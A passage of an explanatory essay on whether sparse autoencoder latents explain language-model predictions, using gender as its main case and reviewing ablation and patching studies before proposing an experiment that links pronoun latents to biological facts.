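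A latent can predict an error without helping to cause it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this with two Gemma 3 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Latent values did predict when a model would answer wrongly, but many of the predictive latents followed the layout of the question. One might fire more strongly whenever the correct answer is labeled A. The researchers therefore scored each latent on four kinds of artifact and dropped any that ranked in the top fifth on at least one. The same screen rejected 95.5 percent of the latents chosen by another error-detection method.

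They then changed the remaining latents one at a time, which shifted the model's preference between the correct answer and the best wrong one more than changing random latents did. But the model rarely switched to the correct answer, and the direction of the shift wasn't stable when the researchers reordered the answers or changed the prompt format. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the latents that correlate best with a behavior aren't the best ones for steering a model to produce it. So the commenter was right to rely on an ablation instead of a correlation.

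### A worked ablation

Suppose a model is about to predict a pronoun for Mrs Patel, and a "woman" latent has a value of 4.0. Each unit of the latent adds 0.6 to the score, or *logit*, of "she" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "he". Setting the latent to zero lowers the difference between the two logits by 4.0 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 3.2. The table omits all other tokens.

| | With the latent | Latent set to zero |
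|---|---|---|
| Score of "she" minus score of "he" | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Probability of "she" | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Loss if the text continues with "she" | 0.22 nats | 1.95 nats |
| Loss if the text continues with "he" | 1.62 nats | 0.15 nats |

The ablation makes the model much worse at predicting "she" and much better at predicting "he". A change in pronoun probabilities therefore doesn't by itself show that a latent reduces error, which also depends on how often each pronoun follows. Removing the latent raises the average loss by about 1.1 nats if "she" follows 80 percent of the time, as the model predicts, but would lower it if "she" followed less than about 46 percent of the time.

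Such an effect is easy to miss in the average loss. If one token in 50 is a pronoun of this kind and the latent matters nowhere else, the loss averaged over the whole text rises by only 0.022 nats per token. For comparison, the average loss of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is about 3.1 nats. To show that an effect is sparse, a researcher has to find the few places where the loss rises and check that it hardly changes elsewhere. The commenter mentioned the pronouns but gave no figures for other tokens.

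### Estimating the effect of every latent

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned such ablations into a systematic method. They measure the importance of a latent by its *indirect effect*:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *a* is the latent's value and *m* is any number computed from the model's output. The researcher takes two texts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and runs the model on the first while setting the latent to its value on the second. The "do" stands for this intervention. If *m* is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", a large effect means that the latent strongly influences the choice of verb. When there is only one text, the researcher sets the latent to zero instead. If *m* is the prediction error, the indirect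 effect in the pronoun example is 1.95 − 0.22 = 1.73 nats.

The exact formula needs a separate run of the model for each latent, which soon becomes too expensive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the method to a model with 26 layers, whose SAEs have 425,984 latents between them. Even after leaving out every latent that has the same value on both texts, between about 10,700 and 31,100 remain for each pair. Marks and colleagues therefore use an approximation based on the gradient, the slope of *m* as the latent's value changes:

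$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

The estimate is the slope at the latent's actual value multiplied by the distance the value would move. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run give this estimate for every latent at once.

The approximation is exact when *m* changes in a straight line. In the pronoun example, the difference in scores changes by 0.8 for each unit of the latent, so the estimate is 0.8 × (0 − 4.0) = −3.2, which is correct. But prediction error follows a curve. At a latent value of 4.0, the model already gives "she" a fairly high probability, and the slope is only about 0.16 nats per unit. The estimated effect of removing the latent is 0.63 nats, far below the true 1.73. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most of their latents but too low in some of the earliest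 parts of the model. They used a version that takes more computation and averages the slopes at ten evenly spaced values between the two endpoints. In the pronoun example, this version gives 1.84 nats, which is much closer to the true effect.

### The agreement test

Marks and colleagues also edited a profession classifier by removing gender-related latents, but they mainly tested the method on grammar. They used Pythia-70M, the same small model in which the commenter had looked for a gender latent. The model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" in four kinds of sentence. The verb directly followed the subject in some ("The parents"), while a phrase with another noun came between them in others ("The secretaries near the cars").

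The researchers treated SAE latents as parts of the model. They rewrote each activation as the sum of its latents plus the part that the SAE failed to rebuild, and called each latent or leftover part at a given token position a *node*. A *sparse feature circuit* is the set of nodes with large indirect effects, together with the connections between them. To find out how much a circuit explains, they set every node outside it to its average value and computed

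$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *C* is the circuit, *M* the whole model and ∅ the model with every node at its average. If the whole model favors the right verb by 2.0, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 1.2, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.6.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behavior on this task, whereas circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Removing a few nodes destroyed the model's performance, while with neurons it took hundreds. Human raters also found the latents in these circuits easier to interpret than latents chosen at random. This is good evidence for the commenter's claim, and much stronger than a single change in pronouns, because it shows that a small set of latents accounts for most of a behavior.

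The comparison with neurons does favor the SAEs somewhat. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as its activations had dimensions, so the researchers had many more units to choose from. Some nodes were also error nodes rather than latents. Each error node contains the whole vector of whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct at that point, and the SAEs left between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an error node with a neuron isn't fair, so they also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing those in the attention and MLP blocks did less damage.

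A small reconstruction error can therefore include something the model needs for its predictions. If so, the latents may explain part of a prediction well while the rest depends on activity the SAE leaves out.

The researchers raised the threshold for including a node to get a circuit small enough to examine by hand. This left 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some latents in this circuit detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. Others detect where the inserted clause ends, which lets the model move information about the subject to that point. The explanation is clear and plausible, but it covers only about a fifth of what the model does on this task.

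The agreement test uses handwritten pairs of sentences. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues grouped ordinary passages automatically and built circuits from the model's loss on the actual next token, which is the most literal version of explaining prediction error. In one group, where the model had to continue a numbered series, some latents handled succession in general, while others detected a narrow pattern such as "A3 ... A" and so promoted "4". The researchers found thousands of such circuits but consider how to evaluate them an open problem.

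### SAEs trained on the model's predictions

An SAE can also learn from the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They put the SAE's output in place of the original activation, run the rest of the model with its weights fixed, and train the SAE on the loss

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i(x)$$

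Here *y* stands for the original model's probabilities and *ŷ* for its probabilities with the SAE in place, while φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Even this isn't quite training on prediction error, because the loss doesn't include the token that came next. In the pronoun example, removing the latent causes a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats, using the original probabilities as weights. This equals the rise in average loss, but only because the example assumes that "she" follows as often as the model predicts. Where a model's probabilities are wrong, an end-to-end SAE learns to reproduce them.

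The results suggest that standard SAEs use many latents for things that hardly affect predictions. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, replacing the activations with the output of a standard SAE with about 69 active latents per token raised the model's loss by about 0.145 nats. An end-to-end SAE raised it by the same amount with only about 28. With the same number of active latents, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45 percent as much as the standard ones did. Giving the standard SAEs more latents or more training data didn't noticeably help. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs capture some structure of the dataset that isn't very useful for explaining the model. This fits the commenter's qualification that not all latents are good.

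However, the end-to-end SAEs, which were trained only on the output, produced quite different activations in later layers, so the model may have reached nearly the same predictions through different computations. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds also had quite different latents. Evidently many sets of latents can preserve a model's predictions, and most of them can't be the variables the model uses.

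Adding a penalty for changing the later activations largely solved both problems, though it required somewhat more active latents (about 37 per token). This result complicates the commenter's pragmatic standard, because a set of latents can explain next-word prediction in the sense of reproducing it and still misrepresent how the model does it.

### What makes a latent fire and what it promotes

People usually label a latent by the texts on which it fires, but this can be a poor guide to its effect on predictions. In one SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, a latent seemed to fire on words that start with "S". But ablation showed that for the word "short", a latent specific to that word had taken over its effect on predictions.

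More generally, the latents that best reflect the text so far are often not the ones that most directly change the next word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that each latent's direction most directly favors. A latent's *input score* is high if the words on which it fires most strongly are on its list. Its *output score* is high if turning it up after a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") makes a word on the list much more likely.

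Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary", but turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero but makes the word "hair" more likely. Turning it up moderately gave a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

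Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures. They may still be useful, because they could affect the output through later layers in ways that the list of 20 tokens doesn't capture.

The distinction also partly explains why SAEs have steered models poorly. On the benchmark Wu and colleagues used, Arad and colleagues raised the steering score at one layer from 0.29 to 0.55 by excluding latents with low output scores. Asking the model to include the concept still scored higher, at 1.08.

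*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what makes a latent fire with what it promotes when turned up. A language-model agent wrote a separate description of each. Both descriptions passed the researchers' tests for 215 latents in Gemma 2 2B. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for 29.3 percent of these latents, different but related concepts for 63.7 percent, and concepts with no clear connection for the remaining 7 percent. For example, a latent that fires on tourism promotes place names such as "Malibu" and "Puglia", and one that fires on "progress" promotes British forms such as "whilst".

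The researchers used a language model to make these classifications and reviewed the results. But the overall pattern fits a system that predicts the next word, since a text about tourism is quite likely to go on to name a destination. A gender latent that fires on "Mrs" and "aunt" and promotes "she" would likewise fire on one concept and promote a different but related one. The label "gender" hides this difference, and the commenter's ablation tests only what the latent promotes. For similar reasons, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes between similarity in latents' direction, in the texts they fire on, and in how removing them changes the output.

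A latent's effect can also vary from one text to another. The worked ablation assumed that each unit of the latent always adds 0.6 to the score of "she". Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether real latents are this regular in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all tokens. They used three kinds of SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

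They examined latents that help the model connect cities with countries, such as Paris with France. Of the 10,632 that had enough measurable effects, only 25 pushed the scores in one consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied in a few regular ways. The researchers also chose 239 latents that were active whenever the model performed operations such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt. Three of these had a consistent direction, and most of the others had no clear pattern.

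That is understandable, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising the scores of different words. The study covers only one layer, so the proportions may differ in other layers. We also may not be able to infer what a latent does in a biology text from a result about pronouns in a few sentences.

### What an effect on prediction implies about the world

Hoang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that a latent can matter for prediction without tracking anything outside the text. In one task, the prompt is a string of random words in which a short sequence occurs twice, and the model has to give the word that followed the sequence the first time. On cases that the model got right, removing five latents of a top-k SAE reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 65 percent. Removing five other latents with similar activity left it at about 96 percent on average. The first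 five latents help the model predict these texts, but random words don't describe anything, so the latents had no fact about the world to track in this task.

In a less extreme example from grammar, English speakers write "the scissors are" even for a single pair. To predict the verb, a model has to follow the noun's grammatical number, and a latent that followed the number of objects would get this case wrong. The circuits for subject–verb agreement are among the best evidence that latents explain next-word prediction, and this agreement is a regularity of text.

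But if a latent helps to predict text, it would be just as wrong to infer that it tracks only text. Paris is in France whatever anybody writes, and a model that represents this fact can use it to complete a sentence about Paris. Ablating that representation would affect the model's predictions, just as ablating the latents that copy random words does.

The commenter's argument is therefore a good defense of SAEs as a tool for studying models, provided that researchers test the latents they rely on. But it does not resolve the disagreement with the post's author.

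The news reports in the earlier example show how an ablation could be more informative. In 900 of the 1,000 reports, the gendered words agree with the person's sex. Suppose one "woman" latent follows the words and another follows the person's sex, and both affect the scores as in the worked ablation. In those 900 reports, removing either latent raises the loss on "she" from 0.22 to 1.95 nats.

The results differ in the 40 reports where the reporter used the wrong pronoun. If a report calls a woman "he", the latent that follows her sex fires and makes "he" less likely, so removing it lowers the loss on the next "he" from 1.62 to 0.15 nats. The latent that follows the words doesn't fire, so removing it changes nothing. If a report calls a man "she", only the latent that follows the words fires, and removing it raises the loss.

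So a researcher who kept only the latents that reduce prediction error would, in these reports, reject a latent because it represents the person correctly. The same result would be useful evidence for a researcher who wants to know what a latent tracks. The test would be harder with a real model, which may adapt to the reporter's usage after a sentence or two and stop relying on its information about the person. The researcher would then have to measure the effect at the first wrong pronoun, before the model adapts.

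## Gender, from pronouns to biology

An ablation can also show whether a latent that affects pronouns matters for anything else. *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability*, the LessWrong post that started the dispute, asked whether a model could still talk about anisogamy without its gender feature.

Nobody in the discussion had tested this. The commenter had looked for a gender latent only in the very small Pythia-70M and expected no such link there. A model of that size probably encodes too little biology to lose much of it. The author quoted a fluent answer from GPT-4o, a far larger model. The answer defined the female as the organism with the larger sex cells, described how this affects mate choice, and mentioned species that change sex.

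A fluent answer shows that a model has the information, but not how the model organizes it. To write "female" after a phrase about larger sex cells, a model has to connect those words, as biology textbooks often do, but it doesn't need the variable that makes it write "she" after "Mary". Howe and Wingate's models similarly learned to translate between copies of a vocabulary, mostly without merging the copies.

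The author's question is also too demanding. Anisogamy means only that a species has sex cells of two sizes, so a model could lose all information about gender and still define the word correctly. It might, however, lose the connection between size and sex. A more informative question is whether removing the gender latent lowers the probability the model assigns to females having the larger cells.

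### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues removed gender latents from the same small model to correct a profession classifier that had learned to rely on people's gender.

The classifier was trained on Pythia-70M's activations for short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer perfectly. On a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, it named the right profession 61.9 percent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender ("professor" for men and "nurse" for women) 87.4 percent of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99 percent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about a quarter of the female professors and male nurses.

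To correct it, they used a method they call SHIFT. They estimated indirect effects to find the 67 latents that mattered most to the classifier on its training data. For each latent, they read the texts on which it fired most strongly and looked at which tokens it promoted. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

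Profession accuracy rose to 88.5 percent, and the classifier's match with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Further training on the same biased biographies brought the figures to 93.1 and 52.0 percent. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0 percent accuracy on profession, so the researchers had corrected nearly the whole problem without any labeled examples of male nurses or female professors. They couldn't do the same with neurons, because essentially none were interpretable enough to judge.

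But the latents they removed may have tracked little more than words such as "she". In 2025, critics on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, pointed out that ten of the 55 latents come from an SAE trained on the model's embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before any layer runs. At that stage "she" has the same vector in every text, so a latent can respond only to which token is present. The critics ablated only these ten latents. In a separate test without an SAE, they deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on what remained.

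| Correction | Profession accuracy (%) | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| Ablate all 55 latents | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Ablate only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Ablate only the other 45 latents | 84 | 58.5 |
| Ablate all 55 latents and retrain | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Delete gendered words, without ablation | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 |

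Deleting a short list of words worked as well as the full method. The comparison slightly favors deletion, because the critics got 93.7 percent with activations from an earlier layer than the one Marks and colleagues used. On the original layer, deletion got 86.5 percent, still far above the uncorrected classifier.

The critics concluded that the biographies are too easy a test, not that SHIFT is a bad method. Their results also don't show that every gender latent in Pythia-70M is token-level, because removing "she" at the embedding also removes whatever later layers would have computed from it, and ablating only the 45 later latents still raised accuracy substantially. But token-level features are enough for this task, so success on it can't show that an SAE has found a more abstract concept of gender, let alone one that extends to biology.

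### Gender in two larger models

*Micro-experiment*, an informal post, examines how Gemma 2 2B completes "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". These sentences contain no pronouns or titles, so the model has to get the gender from the name. The post uses attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal unit contributes to an output through the units that come after it. Gender-related units accounted for 73.8 percent of the measured contribution to "woman" after "Mary", but only 28.8 percent of the contribution to "man" after "John".

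The post doesn't specify what type of units these are, but they probably come from *transcoders* rather than SAEs, since researchers usually build such graphs from transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-layer transcoders as an extension of SAEs. Transcoders and SAEs both break the model's activity into sparse units, so the result is relevant, but it isn't direct evidence about SAEs.

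Slightly negative steering of the female units changed "woman" to "man", but much stronger negative steering of the male units never produced a female noun. The post suggests that the model treats people as male unless something indicates otherwise. Suppose "man" starts with a score 2 points higher than "woman", female units add 4 points to "woman" after "Mary", and male units add 1 point to "man" after "John". Removing the female units then changes the answer for Mary to "man", but removing the male units still leaves "man" 2 points ahead for John.

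This result rests on one sentence per gender, so it only suggests how the model works. But it exposes a problem for the author's question about anisogamy. In a model like this, removing a "woman" latent makes the model treat the person as a man rather than as someone without a gender. Removing a "man" latent might change no pronouns, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the latent had nothing to do with gender.

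Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model uses the same latents to recognize gender and to apply gender stereotypes. They gave an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B lists of eight items and asked it to label each item "female" or "male". Some lists contained first names, for which the right label is fairly clear, and others contained professions, which have no right label. They measured stereotyping by how far the model's labels for professions departed from an even split between female and male.

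They ranked SAE latents by their estimated effect on the labels and ablated the top 100 in each layer. When they chose latents using the names, stereotyping fell by 6.1 percent and accuracy on names rose by 0.8 percent. They conclude that the model's gender stereotypes are largely separate from its ability to recognize gender.

For gender, that conclusion rests on a small effect. If a model labeled nurses female 90 percent of the time, a 6.1 percent fall in this measure would lower that to about 89 percent. In the experiment, nearly all of the 41 professions kept the same score, while a few, including cook and chief executive, moved much closer to an even split. The results for race were stronger. Stereotyping fell by 34.2 percent, and accuracy on names fell by 2.1 percent.

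Most of the ablated latents fired on formal phrases, technical terms and academic language, so they were not gender latents in any ordinary sense. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses such language as a proxy for competence, which it associates with particular groups. The researchers had chosen latents for their estimated influence on how the model labels names, but removing them did not make the model worse at that task. Either the estimates were poor or the model had other ways to reach the same answer.

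These results show that a model can keep recognizing gender when an ablation changes some of its other gendered answers, though not that it uses one latent to recognize women and another to stereotype them. A latent that matters for one gendered task may therefore not matter for another, such as connecting females with eggs.

### Grammatical gender across languages

Many languages also have grammatical gender, which often has nothing to do with people. In French, the word for a table is feminine, and so is the word for a sentry (*une sentinelle*), even when the sentry is a man. In German, the ordinary word for a girl, *Mädchen*, is neuter. A latent that follows grammatical gender therefore tracks a fact about words, even if the latent is very abstract.

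Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, 2025) found evidence of such latents in two models with 8 billion weights each, Llama 3 and Aya 23. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text. Then, using sentences in 23 languages, they trained one probe for each combination of a language and a grammatical property, and estimated which latents most affected each probe.

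For some grammatical properties, up to half of the 32 most influential latents were the same across languages. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages with grammatical gender. The researchers ablated every latent that was influential in at least two languages. In Llama 3, this lowered the probes' average performance over all the properties to 61 percent. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 67 percent.

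Some latents are shared between grammatical properties. The sets for "masculine" and "singular" overlapped by 40.6 percent, compared with an average of 13.9 percent for pairs of properties. Brinkmann and colleagues find this understandable because languages often express gender and number together, as in the French *il* ("he"), which is both masculine and singular.

This is some of the best support for the LessWrong author's claim that SAEs find abstract features of words and text. Like the Byzantine Empire latent, the latent that matters in 15 languages is clearly more than token-level, but it may track only a rule of grammar. The probe results don't show how closely it is tied to people, because grammatical gender usually matches social gender when a noun refers to a person. A researcher could test exceptions, such as the French word for "sentry", which is feminine even when the sentry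 is a man. The latent would fire as it does for other feminine words if it follows the noun, and as it does for men if it follows the person.

Grammatical agreement is easy to mistake for a male default, even when trying to avoid the error. *Micro-experiment* used sentences in other languages, including German and Spanish, to test whether Gemma's male default was universal. After a German sentence that began "Die Person war ein junger", the model gave an 81 percent probability to male or masculine nouns and none to female ones. But *ein junger* is already masculine, so correct grammar alone would produce much the same result. A reader pointed this out, and the author suspected a similar problem with the Spanish sentence.

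### From anatomy to pronouns

The experiment that comes closest to the biological part of the question used medical text. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for where OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, represents a patient's gender. They asked it to write short descriptions of imaginary patients with a given disease. Women made up 94 percent of the imaginary patients with multiple sclerosis and 98 percent of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, compared with about 76 and 64 percent of real patients in the United States.

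The model's association between disease and gender is therefore much stronger than the real one. Some of the difference could come from the sampling setting the researchers used to generate text, which makes likely words even more likely. But if the model had given "female" a probability of 0.64 for sarcoidosis, that setting would have raised it only to about 0.70. When the model writes about a typical patient, its gender variable evidently doesn't follow how common the disease is among women and men.

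Ahsan and colleagues changed the patients' gender by *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one text into the model's processing of another. They ran the model on "The patient is Male" and saved the output of one MLP block at the word "Male", then replaced the block's output at the end of the disease's name with this vector. At its normal size the vector had little effect, but when they doubled it, every patient with either disease became male. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson became Mr. John Smith, still with multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and diabetes. The text stayed about as fluent as before.

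This could still be a token-level effect, since the vector came from the word "Male". The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a vector from the word "prostate" in a request to describe a patient with prostate cancer. The request contained no gendered word, but after scaling, the vector also made every patient male. A vector from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8 to 96 percent without scaling.

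They then tried the "prostate" vector on sentences unrelated to medicine, such as "The nurse was fired because". They chose 46 sentences that the model had continued with a female pronoun, and used 20 of them to find a good scale for the vector. Patching changed the pronoun to male in 25 of the remaining 26. The last one also changed when they increased the scale.

So the model's activation at an anatomical word contains information that later layers can use to choose a pronoun for a nurse or a secretary. This result is harder to explain by gendered words alone than anything in the SHIFT experiment, and it makes it much less likely that medical knowledge and pronouns are wholly separate in this model.

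It still doesn't show that one variable handles both. The patched vector contained everything the MLP block wrote at "prostate", and the researchers multiplied it by five. The model might have one direction for male anatomy and another that simply promotes "he" after male medical terms, and patching would have copied both. An SAE could split the vector into latents to patch one at a time, but Ahsan and colleagues didn't use one.

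The experiment also runs from anatomy to pronouns, whereas the LessWrong author asked about the opposite direction. In a second experiment, which is closer in that respect, the researchers took hospital notes about 1,000 women with anxiety and replaced gendered terms with "patient". They then patched in a vector for "Female" or "Male" and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. On average, the model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "Female" vector than with the "Male" one. Stating the gender in words made a difference of 3.6 points. On a diagnosis task, changing the model's representation of the gender of a patient with a cough shifted the average rank of the correct diagnosis by 0.24 places.

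A representation of gender can therefore affect medical judgments as well as pronouns. But depression isn't a fact about anatomy, and women may be diagnosed with it more often for social reasons. For this experiment, the researchers deliberately left out notes that discussed pregnancy or other conditions specific to one sex. That was sensible for studying bias, but a variable for biological sex would matter most in those notes. The experiments didn't measure whether patching a patient's gender to male also removes a history of pregnancies.

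Sentence completions also suggest that biological information affects the gendered words a model writes. A University of Oxford article reports that language models tend to complete "The person that has testosterone is" with "man". It also reports that every model the researchers tested had learned a binary, essentialist concept of gender, which was more entrenched in larger models. However, sentence completions can't show whether a single internal variable is responsible.

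Gender also shows why a stronger link isn't always better. A woman with polycystic ovary syndrome may have a high testosterone level. A model that used a single variable for everything would confuse gender with biological sex. *Gender Trouble*, a study of how 16 language models encode gender, warns that this confusion could lead a system to misdiagnose patients because of wrong assumptions about their anatomy.

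### Countries as a comparison

Countries are a simpler case, where the model does seem to use one concept for several kinds of fact. Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and it answered correctly every time. They linked SAE latents in neighboring layers whose values rose and fell together across the prompt, and dropped latents that fire on more than 1 percent of ordinary text. This left small groups of latents spanning the model's layers.

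The main group for China was the same for questions about its capital and its currency. When the researchers ablated it, the model stopped answering "Beijing" and named other capitals, most often Madrid. The ablation had removed the information about which country the question concerned, but not that it asked for a capital. When they also amplified the group for Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja". Across all ten countries, replacing one country with another in this way gave the expected answer 98 percent of the time for capitals, 93 percent for currencies and 96 percent for languages. The questions had a different form from the ones the researchers had used to find the groups.

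A shared gender concept should behave the same way. If a researcher replaced a "female" group with a "male" one, the model should write "he" instead of "she", "prostate" instead of "ovary" and "sperm" instead of "eggs", while keeping to the topic of each sentence.

However, the country results may have a simpler explanation. Every question about China contained the word "China", and the country groups mostly began in the model's first layer. Ablating such a group could have the same effect as deleting the word from the question, which would spoil any answer about China whether or not the model stores its facts about China together. A stricter test would describe the country without naming it, for example by mentioning the Great Wall. Gender has the same problem, since pronouns, medicine and reproduction are all easy to connect in texts that use the word "female".

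The method worked less well for verbs, changing one into another only 48 percent of the time, so a failure to find a shared gender group wouldn't show that none exists. But Deng and colleagues found that groups of latents captured a concept more completely than single latents. This is another reason not to test anisogamy by ablating one "gender latent", especially as other latents may have absorbed part of what it would otherwise represent.

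### An experiment that would test the link

No one seems to have published an experiment that ablates pronoun latents and then tests the model on facts about sex cells. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Gemma 2 9B would be a reasonable choice, because SAEs for it are already public and it is large enough to answer some biology questions correctly.

The researcher would first find latents that affect pronouns by comparing sentences that differ only in a clue to gender, such as "Mary said that" and "John said that", and estimating each latent's effect on the odds of "she" against "he". The clues should include names, titles and words for relatives, so that the selection doesn't depend on one kind of clue. Labels would be a poor guide to which latents affect pronouns. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs SAE latents, labels one in GPT-2 small "words related to gender issues", which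 sounds like a topic of discussion, and the latent may have no effect on pronouns. Deng and colleagues also found that no latent in their groups for Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

The next step is to ablate the whole set and measure answers about people, medicine and reproduction. A convenient measure is the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one:

$$m = \ln p(\text{right}) - \ln p(\text{wrong})$$

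The share of the model's preference that the ablation removes is then

$$R = 1 - \frac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}}$$

An *R* of 0 means nothing changed, 1 means the model now gives both answers equal probability, and above 1 means it gives the wrong answer a higher probability. The figures below are invented.

| Sentence and possible answers | *m* before | *m* after | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
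| "Mary said that" (she / he) | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.90 |
| "Mary had surgery for cancer of the" (ovary / prostate) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "Compared with the sex cells of males, those of females are" (larger / smaller) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| "Compared with red blood cells, white blood cells are" (larger / smaller) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.05 |

The blood cell sentence is a control with the same form and possible answers as the sentence about sex cells, but it doesn't involve sex. Both lose 5 percent in this example, so the small loss on sex cells probably reflects slight general damage to the model. The answers are "larger" and "smaller" because a latent that only promotes feminine words would affect an answer like "female" without playing any part in the model's knowledge of biology.

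Another control is to ablate the same number of latents that are unrelated to gender but fire about as often and as strongly. The researcher should also apply the procedure to a concept that the model is known to share between tasks. If the method can't detect sharing there, we can't expect it to detect sharing for gender.

A model may treat people as male by default, so the researcher should also swap the latents' values, giving Mary's sentence the values from John's. If the model uses a shared variable for gender, *R* should then rise above 1 for all the sentences about Mary. Setting latents to zero is less effective than swapping at distinguishing a model that no longer represents Mary's gender from one that has fallen back on its default.

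The main possible results would mean different things:

| Pronouns | Sex-specific medicine | Sex cells | Control facts | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Unchanged | The model uses some of the same variables for all three |
| Worse | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | It has a variable for the gender of individual people and stores facts about reproduction separately |
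| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | It represents pronoun gender separately from anatomy, or the set of latents is incomplete |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | The ablation damaged the model generally |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The researcher chose the wrong latents, or the model has other copies of the information |

The most likely outcome is probably that the model gets worse at pronouns and medicine but not at general facts about sex cells. The "prostate" experiment makes some connection between pronouns and medicine plausible, but next-token prediction does little to encourage one between pronouns and sex cells.

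But an unchanged score on sex cells would be hard to interpret by itself. The test sentence contains the word "females", so the model can predict "larger" from that word without using the variable that determines Mary's pronoun. The researcher would also need sentences that require inferring the sex first, such as "The clinic froze the sex cells that Mary donated. Under the microscope, each cell looked unusually", with "large" and "small" as possible answers. If ablation lowered the score on this sentence but not on the general fact, the model would still encode the fact that females have larger sex cells but would be worse at applying it to Mary.

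The missing information might also survive in latents that the researcher overlooked, or in the SAE's reconstruction error. To check, the researcher could train a probe on the activations after the ablation. If the probe can still distinguish women from men, the ablation didn't remove gender. Repeating the test with SAEs of several sizes would also help, since latents can split or merge as the size changes. The researcher could also run the experiment in reverse, by ablating latents found through sentences about eggs and sperm. If this changes pronouns too, the two results together would be much stronger evidence of a shared variable than either alone.

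Sentences in which the usual clues disagree would be the most informative. For example, in a report about a trans woman that mentions her prostate, swapping the pronoun latents might change "she" but not "prostate". That would suggest the model represents gender and anatomy separately, which it must do to predict such a report well.

Male seahorses carry the young in a pouch and give birth to them, but they produce sperm. If a researcher asks whether a seahorse that has just given birth produces eggs or sperm, a model that relies on the usual association between birth and females would output "eggs", while one that uses the facts of seahorse reproduction would output "sperm". Some models may have memorized this famous exception, so the researcher would also want to invent a species, describe which parent carries the young and which has the larger sex cells, and ask which one biologists would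 call female.

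## Features compared with a world whose state is known

Gender is hard to test partly because most texts about people don't come with an independent record of the facts. For a board game, a short program can work out the position after every move from the list of moves, and researchers can compare a model's activations with that position. They can make similar comparisons with maps, proteins and simulated planets.

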